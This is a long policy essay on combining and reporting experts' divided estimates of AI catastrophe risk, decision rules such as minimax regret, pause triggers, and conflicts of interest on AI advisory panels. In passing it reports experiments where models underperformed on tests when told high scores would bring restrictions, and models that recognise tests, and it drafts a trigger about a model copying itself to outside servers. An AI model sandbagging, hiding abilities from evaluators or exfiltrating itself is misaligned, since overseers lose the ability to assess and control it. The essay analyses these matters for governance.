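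The evidence favours Cooke's weights when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, but they have published the data for others to check. There is also a good case for testing experts even if the organiser then weights them equally. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

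### Four experts and three averages

Suppose four experts, using the same definition of an AI catastrophe, estimate the chance of one by a given date at 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 50%. The table shows three ways to combine their estimates. The last column uses the earlier example of a safety rule that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth.

| Method | Combined estimate | The rule pays for itself if a catastrophe would cost more than |
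| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 17.8% | $56 billion |
| Median | 10.5% | $95 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.8% | $260 billion |

If a catastrophe would cost $150 billion, the experts' estimates justify the rule when combined using the mean or the median, but not when combined using the geometric mean of odds. An official who saw the estimates before choosing the formula could therefore pick the one that favoured their preferred policy.

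The mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right, and high answers dominate it. If the most sceptical expert cut their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean would stay at about 17.8%. If the most worried expert raised theirs from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise to 27.8%.

The median uses only the order of the answers and the values in the middle, so it would not change in either case. This protects it from one eccentric expert but also discards what that expert may know. With an even number of experts, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, which here are 19 points apart.

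For the third method, the organiser converts each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event will not happen. The four odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.25 and 1. The fourth root of their product is 0.0399, which the organiser divides by 1.0399 to get a probability of 3.8%. This method treats a doubling of the odds as equally important at any level. It also has the advantage that, if new evidence doubled every expert's odds, the combined estimate would be 7.4% whether the organiser combined the answers before or after the experts updated. With the mean, the estimate would be 30.2% if the organiser combined the answers before the update and 25.5% if after.

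The drawback is that the method relies on experts to tell tiny probabilities apart. If the sceptic moved to 0.001%, the combined estimate would fall from 3.8% to 1.2%, although few people could explain why they believe 0.001% and not the sceptic's original figure. An expert who answered 0% would bring the estimate to zero.

### When not to combine

None of the four experts gave an answer between 1% and 20%, but all three combined estimates fall in that gap. The experts form two camps, one averaging 0.55% and the other 35%, which probably have different accounts of how AI will develop. Evidence about which account is right would be very valuable. A minister who heard only "10.5%" would picture a group of moderately worried advisers and would not know that such evidence was worth seeking.

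Morgan thinks it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgements than to combine them. If the experts rely on very different models, the combined distribution may represent nobody's view. He holds this view most firmly for calculations in which a small change in the input can cause a large change in the result. Suppose a sea wall can withstand a sea-level rise of 1.1 metres, and two experts expect a rise of 0.5 metres while two expect 1.5. Their average of 1 metre implies that the wall will hold, even though half of them expect a flood.

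Officials often want a single number. In *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple* (2015), Morgan accepts that a single number would make their lives easier but says they should not hide behind a mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), Keith treats difficulty in combining opinions as a warning to look for another kind of policy analysis. For AI, that could mean finding measures that make sense whether the estimate is 0.55% or 35%, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents.

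Refusing to combine expert estimates has a drawback, because a minister who receives four numbers will probably average them informally or trust the most persuasive expert. Combining them is reasonable when the estimates are close together and the experts reason about the question in broadly the same way. The hospital question may well meet both conditions.

### Where the methods fail for AI

Good seed questions exist for some AI topics. An organiser could ask how the next major model will score on a hacking test, and know the answer within months. But skill at predicting test scores may have little to do with judging whether humanity will lose control of AI in 2060, and there are no past catastrophes of that kind to ask about. The answer about 2060 will also come too late to correct the weights given to each expert.

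Morgan has a more basic doubt about whether anyone has predictive expertise on a given topic. He thinks such expertise is less likely to exist for questions that depend more on human behaviour and less on natural science and well-tested models. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies, governments and criminals do, as well as on the technology.

AI experts also share teachers, employers and reading. If the two worried experts in the example got their views from the same scenario, it might be fairer to count them as one expert at 35%, which would lower the mean to 12%. If the two sceptics relied on the same argument, counting them once would instead raise the mean to 23.5%. The organiser cannot use a formula to decide which correction to make, so experts should list their main sources when they give their reasons.

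The choice of experts can matter even more. Adding a fifth expert who says 0.1% would lower the median from 10.5% to 1%, while adding one who says 50% would raise it to 20%, a twentyfold difference between the two results. The ice-sheet organisers could look for people who had recently published on ice sheets, but there is no similarly simple test for expertise in AI catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people know both how developers build AI and the field in which it might do harm.

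That shortage has led some researchers to try language models as simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) takes this approach and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. Workshop participants wanted to test the approach but worried about how little evidence supports it. Simulated panels would be much cheaper, but ten copies of one model share all their training data, so their agreement should count for little more than one opinion.

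An organiser can still get useful combined estimates for near-term questions, such as the one about hospitals, by testing the experts with seed questions and fixing the formula before the answers arrive. For the chance of an AI catastrophe, the organiser should stop after the second estimates and give the minister all four, with each expert's reasons and sources.

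## Writing and using advice when experts stay divided

A minister who receives conflicting estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe needs an explanation of the conflict and a way to choose a policy despite it. Advisers can describe a split in at least five ways. Suppose ten advisers assess whether safety tests would catch dangerous AI models before release. Seven think the tests would catch most of them, while three think the tests would miss many. The table shows how the advice might read in each format.

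| Format | What the minister reads | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One consensus text | "Tests are useful but may miss some dangerous models." | All ten can sign it because it commits them to so little |
| Central view with its spread | "Tests would catch about 70% of dangerous models. Members' estimates run from 20% to 90%." | No reason for the spread |
| Competing explanations | "Seven members expect tests to catch most dangerous models, because earlier models showed their abilities when tested. Three expect tests to miss many, because newer models can recognise a test." | Readers may think the two views have equal support |
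| Minority statement | "Tests would catch most dangerous models. Three members disagree and explain why in an annex." | Busy readers skip the annex |
| Conditional advice | "If models cannot recognise the tests, the tests will catch about 80% of dangerous ones. If models can, the tests will catch about 30%." | Little help if nobody can find out which condition holds |

Conditional advice, which says what follows if a disputed claim is true and what follows if it is false, is often the best format for a divided group. For example, members who disagree about whether AI models can recognise when they are being tested may still agree on what follows in each case. They can then all sign the advice, and the minister learns which question to investigate next. If nobody can answer that question before the decision, the minister needs the competing explanations and the number of members who support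 each.

A consensus text is fine when members agree, but trying to reach one can hide disagreement. *Qualichem In Vivo*, a study of how scientists judge animal experiments, found that experts who applied the same criteria often rated a study's quality differently. It warns that strong personalities can dominate a committee while others keep their doubts to themselves. The seven-to-three split also describes only these ten advisers. Officials chose them, so the minority view on the committee may not be a minority view among scientists generally.

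An existing committee can easily start publishing minority statements. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary by researchers who study meaning, reports the contributors' average support for each definition and their average confidence in it, and prints any dissents unedited. Dissenters could stay anonymous, but all of them chose to sign. Advisers on AI might be less willing to sign because their employers and governments may be watching, so a panel should offer anonymity too.

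### The case for visible dissent

The political theorists Moore and MacKenzie (2020) argue in *Policymaking During Crises* that open disagreement protects advice from misuse. Leaders under pressure are tempted either to dismiss unwelcome advice as political or to claim that they are only following the experts. Both become harder when advisers publish their disagreements and the reasons for them. A minister deciding on face masks, for example, cannot easily present the decision as simply following "the science" if the public can see which assumptions the modellers dispute.

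Published dissent also makes it easier to change course because the reasons for the alternative are already on record. American officials had given the public no such reasons before they reversed their advice on masks in April 2020. Moore and MacKenzie add that disagreement improves the advice, since experts become overconfident when nobody challenges them.

Moore and MacKenzie suggest that committees publish carefully written minority statements, or vote. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health have voted on whether substances cause cancer, and the votes showed that different disciplines judge risk differently. More ambitiously, a standing assembly of experts could debate in public, or rival groups could question each other as in a tribunal. Moore and MacKenzie do not want ordinary committees to publish their full deliberations, because members might speak less freely. Their public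 assembly would have the same problem, so minority statements seem the better place to start. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* also supports minority statements, and cites Pamuk's suggestion that expert bodies adopt dissenting opinions like those of the US Supreme Court.

Critics reply that visible dissent invites cherry-picking, since a lobbyist can quote three dissenting advisers and leave out the seven in the majority. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes research by Aklin and Urpelainen on how this might work. Support for environmental policies fell significantly when they suggested to people that 80% of scientists, rather than 98%, agreed on an environmental question. If the true figure is 98%, people who hear 80% have been misled, but if it is 80%, their support has fallen because they are better informed. The objection is therefore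 strongest where dissent is rare. Experts on AI catastrophe are so divided that leaving out the split would mislead readers more than reporting it. A panel can still make selective quotation harder by putting the number of members who hold each view in the same sentence as the view.

Visible dissent can also delay a rule, because its opponents can cite any disagreement as a reason to wait for more research. Advisers can limit this by stating which measures the dissenters would support anyway. For instance, the three advisers who distrust the tests might still want the government to require the tests. Before the advice arrives, the minister can also announce a date for the decision.

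### How people react to expert disagreement

Moore and MacKenzie cite a study in which precise numerical ranges made people more aware of uncertainty without appreciably reducing their trust. This is good evidence for printing ranges but weak evidence for publishing dissent, because a range around an estimate is different from a dispute between experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments and found that numerical ranges had positive effects or none, whereas showing disagreement among experts never had positive effects.

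Who dissents also matters, though less than it should. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 100 Australian students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. In the first, each student read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and another person with a similar title called it debatable. All three groups trusted the scientist less when the critic specialised in the subject. The critic's vested interests had much less influence. Students' trust in the scientist averaged 6.3 out of 10 when the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills, and 6.05 when the critic had none. The other two groups largely ignored vested interests.

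These articles were about neutral subjects, such as how high a bird flies on moonlit nights, so reactions to a dispute about AI might be stronger. Every article also included a critic, so the experiments cannot show how much trust people lose when they learn that experts disagree.

The Narwhal's *We're Easily Confused About What Experts Really Think, New Research Shows* reports on experiments by Koehler, who found that quoting experts on both sides may distort how much agreement people see. People had trouble describing the balance of opinion even after seeing it in a graph. Printing "seven of ten" beside a view is still sensible, but it will not prevent every misreading.

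Agreement among experts does not always persuade people. *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive* reports that on uncontroversial subjects, people found an expert panel more convincing when its members agreed. Agreement did not help when the subject was the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law that divides the parties, apparently because people assumed that a panel in favour of the law consisted mostly of Democrats. Agreement became persuasive again when people learned that half the members were Republicans. One of the studies included few Republicans, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a panel advising on AI should publish its members' earlier positions on AI risk along with its conclusions.

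Overall, the experiments indicate that visible disagreement often somewhat reduces trust in experts, but they do not show that advisers should hide it. Most of them measure reactions within minutes, so they cannot show how people react when they discover years later, as they did with BSE, that officials had left out the doubts. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), an essay on risk communication, recommends that experts who cannot credibly claim consensus admit uncertainty and avoid "dueling Ph.D.s". A panel can follow that advice by having both camps sign one description of what they dispute.

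### How the two AI reports word disagreement

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. The writers must say where and why experts disagree, and dissent from the advisory panel can appear in footnotes or an appendix.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues mostly describe competing explanations. On loss of control, they write that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. This explains well why experts disagree, but a minister cannot tell how many hold each view,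 because "some experts" could mean a twentieth of the field or half of it.

Bengio and colleagues come closer to conditional advice in their section on jobs. Economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Bengio and colleagues expect milder effects and more time to adapt if AI remains narrow, improves gradually and spreads slowly. They also present four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. They call all four plausible but give no probabilities, so a reader who treats the scenarios as equally likely is adding their own judgement.

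The UN AI Panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's 40 members describe the text as "a broad consensus" and say that no member has to endorse every point. A reader therefore cannot tell whether one member or 15 objected to a particular sentence.

The Panel's treatment of disagreement varies by subject. On the economy, it reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly everything. These figures measure different things, so readers can't compare them directly. In a footnote, the Panel helpfully adds that experts in a survey disagreed mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about whether AI will advance. On elections, it notes that some experts blame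 AI for particular cases of interference and others contest this.

On loss of control, however, the United Nations report states that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and does not mention the experts who find such scenarios implausible. Its seven examples of areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions range from productivity to supply chains, but do not include loss of control. The co-chairs were blunter in the UN press release, where Maria Ressa said the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high. Readers could not tell how many other members would have said the same.

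Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the Panel for smoothing over its members' disagreements. They expect 40 experts from many disciplines and regions to disagree, and think much of a scientific panel's value lies in showing where. They ask the Panel to publish how it handles minority positions and how much agreement it counts as consensus. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel.

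The criticism is fair on loss of control, where experts are most divided, but less so on economics and elections. The members were also in a hurry, and agreeing on 40 people's objections would have taken time. For the full report in 2027, the Panel could at least count how many members support each major finding.

### One finding, rewritten

The United Nations report notes that developers use AI to write most of their new code, and calls this "a feedback loop that some forecasters expect will accelerate capability advances". It does not say who these forecasters are, how much acceleration they expect, or what other forecasters expect.

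Bengio and colleagues give the missing numbers, from a pilot study that asked whether AI progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two. The median AI forecasting expert put the probability at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. In a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20%. A version that shows the split might read:

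> Experts disagree about whether AI will triple the speed of AI progress within a few years. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. People who expect a speed-up argue that each advance helps to produce the next. Doubters reply that large experiments take a long time, even if AI designs them. Superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% for the case where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so the gap may almost close if that happens. These forecasts predate evidence that progress at one developer has roughly doubled in speed. The Panel will ask both groups again by March 2027.

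The last two sentences matter because METR's November estimate for Anthropic may already have changed some of these forecasts. The new version is several times as long as the original, so a panel could not treat every finding this way. It should do so when the disagreement could change a government's decision.

### Choosing a policy between two camps

Suppose a government has three options for a new class of AI models: do nothing, require testing, or pause development for a year. A serious accident would cost 1,000 units. Sceptical advisers put its probability at 0.1% and worried advisers at 10%. Testing costs 1 unit and cuts the risk by 40%. A pause costs 20 units and cuts the risk by 90%.

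The expected loss is the remaining risk multiplied by the harm, plus the cost of the policy. If the worried group is right, testing leaves a 6% chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 60, and the testing itself costs 1, for a total of 61. The last two columns of the table show regret, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Policy | Expected loss if the sceptics are right | Expected loss if the worried group is right | Largest regret | Largest regret if a pause costs 40 |
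| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Testing | 1.6 | 61 | 31 | 11 |
| Pause | 20.1 | 30 | 19.1 | 39.1 |

Testing beats doing nothing when the chance of an accident is above 0.25%, where the expected harm it prevents equals its cost. A pause beats testing when the chance is above 3.8%. Two advisers who estimate the chance at 0.5% and 3% differ sixfold, but both should recommend testing, so the minister doesn't need to settle their dispute. In this case the dispute matters, because the sceptics' estimate is below both thresholds and the worried group's is above both.

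A minister who wants the lowest expected loss must therefore judge how likely each group is to be right. Testing is worthwhile if the worried group has at least a 2% chance of being right, and the pause becomes the best policy if that chance is about 38% or higher.

Minimax regret is a rule for people who don't want to make that judgement. Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy would have been. If the worried group is right, testing loses 61 when a pause would have lost 30, so its regret is 31. If the sceptics are right, the pause loses 20.1 when doing nothing would have lost 1, so its regret is 19.1. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the pause.

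The result depends on the cost of a pause. If a pause costs 40, its largest regret is 39.1 and testing's is 11, so the rule picks testing. The choice switches from a pause to testing at a cost of about 26.

### Values hidden in the method

In this example, minimax regret gives almost the same answer as treating the two groups as equally likely to be right, although it appears to make no judgement about which group is right. With equal weights, the average probability is 5.05%, and the pause has the lower expected loss as long as it costs less than 26.25. A minister who thinks the sceptics are probably right would not accept equal weights if an adviser stated them openly.

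The rule also gives great power to the most extreme adviser. Suppose a pause costs 40 and a new member who puts the risk at 50% joins the committee. If that member is right, testing would lose 301 and a pause only 90, so testing has a regret of 211. The rule then switches back to the pause, however many moderate advisers the committee has, so whoever chooses the members can decide the policy.

Both methods also rely on the figure of 1,000 for the harm. If a second economist valued the lives at stake more highly and doubled the figure to 2,000, minimax regret would favour the pause as long as it cost less than about 51, so the government would pause at a cost of 40. Neither method accounts for who pays for a pause and who is protected by it. Developers and their customers would bear most of the cost, while an accident might mostly hurt people who had never used the product.

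An adviser who presents only one method has therefore made part of the minister's decision. It would be better to show the result under both methods, along with the probabilities and prices at which the result changes. The minister can then choose and explain the choice in public, as with any other judgement about values.

### Plans that can change

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making, which starts from policies instead of probabilities. Analysts calculate how each policy performs under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then try to design a policy that fails in fewer conditions.

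In the example, the minister might want a policy that is at most 15 units worse than the best one, whether a pause costs 20 or 40. Doing nothing fails this standard once the chance of an accident exceeds about 4%. A pause that costs 20 fails when the chance is below 0.8%, and one that costs 40 fails when it is below 4.8%. Testing fails only if a pause costs 20 and the chance is above 6.8%. Testing comes closest, but none of the three policies always meets the standard.

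A fourth policy is to test now and pause only if the results cross a limit that everyone agreed on beforehand. Suppose the tests would trigger a pause 90% of the time if the worried group is right, and 5% of the time if the sceptics are. Suppose also that a pause causes a loss of 20 and the tests a loss of 1. If the worried group is right, the government loses 1 on the tests, then 30 nine times in ten and 60 one time in ten. The average total is 34, which is 4 more than with an immediate pause. If the sceptics are right, the average loss is about 2.6, compared with 20.1 for an immediate pause. Even if a pause causes a loss of 40, the plan is never more than 4 units worse than the best of the original three policies.

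This plan works only if the tests produce results before any accident and catch the danger often enough. If they would catch it less than about 40% of the time, an immediate pause at a cost of 20 would again have the smaller maximum regret. Missed dangers are a real concern because Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A trigger should therefore not depend on test scores alone.

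Governments and aid agencies already use triggers against hunger. The United Nations report describes programmes that send families cash when forecasts predict a failed harvest, before they have to skip meals or sell their belongings. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that this early help gives households more regular and varied meals. Droughts recur, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes, and a false alarm still sends money to poor families, whereas a false alarm about AI could halt useful work across an industry. Sceptics will therefore want strong evidence that an AI trigger works.

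A good trigger specifies what to measure, who will measure it, what action follows and when that action ends. For example, this trigger would be clearer than the warning threshold that METR and Anthropic disputed: "If an independent evaluator finds that a model can copy itself to outside servers in three of ten attempts, or investigators confirm that one has done so, developers must pause work on models of that class within seven days. The pause ends after 90 days unless parliament renews it." The sceptics get a high threshold and an end date, and the worried group gets a response that needs no new argument during a crisis. As with a crux, both groups should agree on the wording before the first test.

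## Handling advocacy and conflicts of interest

An adviser who helps set the conditions that would trigger an AI pause may own shares in a company that the pause would hurt. Another may have spent years campaigning for a pause. A government should treat these cases differently, because the first adviser can remove the conflict by selling the shares, but the second has no similar way to give up an opinion. The government also has to deal with companies, campaigners and rival groups of scientists outside the committee who try to sway or discredit advisers.

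### Interests and opinions

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2024) distinguishes interests from opinions. An author has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. An author who simply holds a strong view has a bias, which the panel handles by also choosing authors with different views.

A professor who runs a charity that campaigns against AI, or who runs a research centre that depends on enthusiasm for AI, may benefit from a finding even if nobody pays for it directly. The IPCC asks authors to declare significant roles of this kind, such as a seat on an advocacy group's board, but does not treat every such role as a conflict.

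Disclosure is enough for a minor interest, such as a small research grant that ended years ago. It takes almost no effort, but readers have to guess how much to discount the advice.

Recusal (standing aside from a discussion or decision) works when an interest affects only part of the committee's work. In September 2020, newspapers reported that Sir Patrick Vallance, the UK's chief scientific adviser, held about £600,000 of shares in GSK, a former employer that was developing a COVID-19 vaccine. The government replied that Vallance had no part in commercial decisions about vaccines. Recusal is harder in AI because the companies compete. A Google employee who stood aside only from discussions of Google could still judge OpenAI, whose setbacks may help Google.

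Balancing the membership of an advisory panel works for differences of opinion, though it uses up seats and can make a fringe view look common. It works poorly for financial conflicts of interest, because employees of two rival developers may disagree about each other's products and still agree that neither company needs regulating.

Barring experts with ties to AI companies makes sense when nearly everything a body does affects those companies. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) bars members of the EU's panel from working for, or having a contract with, any AI provider during their term. The panel can prompt an investigation of a particular model, so a strict rule is sensible. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that companies would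 successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not impartial, as had recently happened in a pharmaceuticals case.

The council also argued that AI companies had spent years investing in think tanks and academics to gain influence. If so, barring their employees removes the most visible conflicts but leaves many others. The Commission partly deals with this by asking candidates about jobs, consultancies and research funding over the previous five years, including funding for their institutions.

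An advisory body that excludes AI company employees loses their knowledge, and few people outside the companies have ever trained a frontier model. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN AI Panel, said in a briefing transcribed by the United Nations that the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The EU's panel can hold hearings with outsiders and publish the conclusions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one advisory council for industry and another for civil society. Both arrangements let experts question company staff without giving those staff a vote, which seems right for a body with influence over individual companies. A body that only reviews published research has less reason to exclude them.

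### Who sees the declarations

Advisory bodies also differ in how much they tell the public. The table draws partly on a comparison by Tucker and colleagues, who accused the UN AI Panel of smoothing over disagreement.

| Body | What the public can see | What happens to a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration, in a searchable database | The agency limits the expert's role or excludes them |
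| World Health Organization (WHO) | Members' interests, before meetings and in reports | Staff decide whether the expert can take part |
| IPCC | Nothing, unless the panel keeps an author despite a conflict | The author gives up the interest, stands aside or leaves |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Each member's declaration and CV | Employees and contractors of AI providers cannot join |
| UN AI Panel | Short biographies and donors' names | The Panel has to write its own rules |

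The IPCC's elected leaders review most declarations in confidence, and the secretariat destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends. The IPCC considers only current interests. If a researcher left an AI company last month and kept no shares, the IPCC would not count the job, but the EU would require the researcher to list it. Confidentiality makes it easier to recruit volunteers who dislike publishing their finances, but it also means outsiders must trust reviewers who want the report to succeed.

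Secrecy about advisers can backfire, as it did for WHO during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. WHO withheld the names of its emergency committee members until the pandemic was over. In 2010 the BMJ reported that makers of antiviral drugs had paid some of the scientists who wrote WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. WHO denied that commercial interests had affected its decisions, but by then many people no longer trusted its assurances. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that such allegations can undermine a report however competent the panel was.

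The EU's chief scientific advisers complete the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Standard Declaration of Interests (DOI) Form*, and the public version of at least one completed form omits private details. AI panels should publish their members' declarations in the same way, because much of the public already suspects that AI companies have too much influence.

### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove its effect on advice, and can make the advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Each volunteer had an adviser who had seen the jar more closely, and some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when volunteers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when the advisers had to disclose it.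 Volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their guesses became less accurate. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate after giving a warning, or exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

Scientific committees differ from the coin-jar experiment because colleagues can challenge an exaggeration, but the evidence from real committees is still discouraging. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes by advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration. Advisers whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval voted for its product about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for the average member. Those with ties to several competing companies showed no such tendency. The agency knew about these ties, so disclosing them had not removed the difference. The ties may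 not have caused the votes, since companies may prefer to hire people who already like their products.

Disclosure can still discourage people from taking on conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so when they would have to disclose it. A panel also needs to know about a conflict before it can ask anyone to stand aside. But publishing declarations is only the easiest part of managing conflicts.

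### The UN AI Panel's money and members

Under the resolution that created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. The General Assembly did not say that the declarations would be published. In its FAQ, the Panel presents the duty to disclose as a safeguard of its impartiality, and the Secretary-General told members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards".

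Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* list their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank, and another co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish technology company. Several others have founded or run smaller firms. The EU's rule would probably exclude the first six members and perhaps some of these founders.

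Four people cannot outvote 36, but they could have more influence in small groups. If the Panel picked five members at random to write a brief at short notice, the group would have a 43% chance of including at least one of the four. A recusal rule is therefore more urgent for briefs than for the annual report.

Panel members can also have ties to governments. One chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is among the Panel's donors. A declaration of interests that covered only companies would omit this tie, although the tie does not show that Japan influences the findings. The United States has objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, according to the Inquirer. The UN office that coordinates the secretariat helped review the candidates.

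The General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget but encouraged states, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions, to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". According to a United Nations transcript, Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, asked governments at the June briefing to keep paying for in-person meetings. In the July report, the United Nations thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation started by eBay's founder.

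Tucker and colleagues object that the report does not list amounts or conditions, or separate cash from help in kind. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. They want a standing conflicts committee, published declarations and pooled funding, so that no government's money pays for a particular product. The request for amounts is hard to refuse because a gift of $10,000 and one of $10 million create different kinds of dependence, and the General Assembly had asked for contributions to be public. The critics' publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed beside the article that it had received money from the Omidyar Network.

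Ahmed (2026) made a sharper accusation in a newspaper article of 25 September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, which reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared donor is a more distant tie than a salary, and someone can fund both a research charity and an AI company without controlling what either publishes. The word "conflicts" could cover anything from a properly declared interest to a broken rule. Itemised accounts and published declarations would let readers judge the accusation.

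The Panel's own statements mostly predate these criticisms. In the July report, the Panel says its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the UN University on administration. In June Ressa told the General Assembly that the pull of governments and an industry-funded field "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table", and that members had "held the line". She was candid about the problem, but outsiders cannot check her assurance. The Panel could answer much of the criticism by publishing information that it or the UN already holds.

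### A co-chair with a public position

Bengio has warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI systems. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that his concern with existential risk shaped how the Panel defines AI and drew attention away from the people who build it. Tucker and colleagues also think the report's priorities mirror the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but want to know how the Panel ranked its topics.

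Most of the July report's seven chapters on separate fields cover subjects other than loss of control, such as health, jobs and children's rights, so Bengio's views did not dominate the text. The complaint about his influence is stronger on loss of control, where the report omits the sceptics. The Panel also chose that subject for its first brief, although any panel could reasonably have chosen the break-in at Hugging Face.

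Under the IPCC's definition, Bengio's opinion is a bias to be balanced, and his post at LawZero is an interest to be declared and assessed. A chair's bias is harder to balance than an ordinary member's because a chair influences the agenda. When a journalist asked in July whether the Panel should make recommendations, Bengio replied that both co-chairs were active in policy debates elsewhere but kept the Panel's science separate. Ressa specified that she was making one remark "not as a panel chair". This separation is hard to maintain when speaking live. At the same event, Bengio said he was agnostic about how soon AI might improve itself, then described "my role" as warning about it. A listener could not easily tell whether he meant his role as a researcher or as a co-chair.

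### When scientists organise themselves

Experts outside the official system can set up a rival to it. Independent SAGE, which began work in May 2020, broadcast its meetings, so anyone could check its reasoning. It offered a useful correction by arguing early on that local public health teams should trace contacts. The Commons committees later criticised the government's centralised system on similar grounds.

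Independent SAGE also campaigned for policies, including an attempt to eliminate the virus from Britain. It was entitled to do so, but its name could easily lead viewers to mistake it for a second official committee. Some of its members also served in the official SAGE system, including Susan Michie, who sat on SAGE's behavioural sub-group.

In October 2020 the Great Barrington Declaration, by researchers at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, proposed that people at low risk from COVID-19 should live normally and build up immunity while society protected the vulnerable. Less than two weeks later, another group of scientists published the John Snow Memorandum in The Lancet, which called this "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence".

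The Great Barrington Declaration was right to press the harm that lockdowns did to children and poorer workers, since SAGE had no economic counterpart. But it gave no convincing plan for protecting older people who lived with younger relatives or depended on carers. About five weeks later, the first large vaccine trials succeeded, which made delaying infections much more valuable. The John Snow Memorandum also overreached when it stated that there was no evidence of lasting immunity after infection. The virus had been known for less than a year, so, as with BSE in 1989, too little time had passed for the lack of evidence to mean much.

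Both texts attracted thousands of signatures, but the Great Barrington website accepted some fake ones, such as "Dr Johnny Bananas". Even the genuine signatures could not show how scientists as a whole were divided, because the signatories had selected themselves.

The official reaction to the Great Barrington Declaration also did damage. Four days after the declaration, Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health, emailed colleagues calling for "a quick and devastating published take down". When the email became public in 2021, the declaration's supporters could cite it as proof that officials had wanted to discredit them. Officials would have done better to ask the declaration's supporters and critics the same questions, such as how to protect a grandmother in a crowded flat, and publish the answers side by side.

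### Letters and lobbying on AI

AI has also had rival open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That October, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a statement arguing that openness would make AI safer and that tight corporate control could be dangerous. A panel should read such letters for their arguments and ignore the number of names. If 1,000 people in a field of 100,000 sign a letter, anywhere from 1% to all of the field may agree with it.

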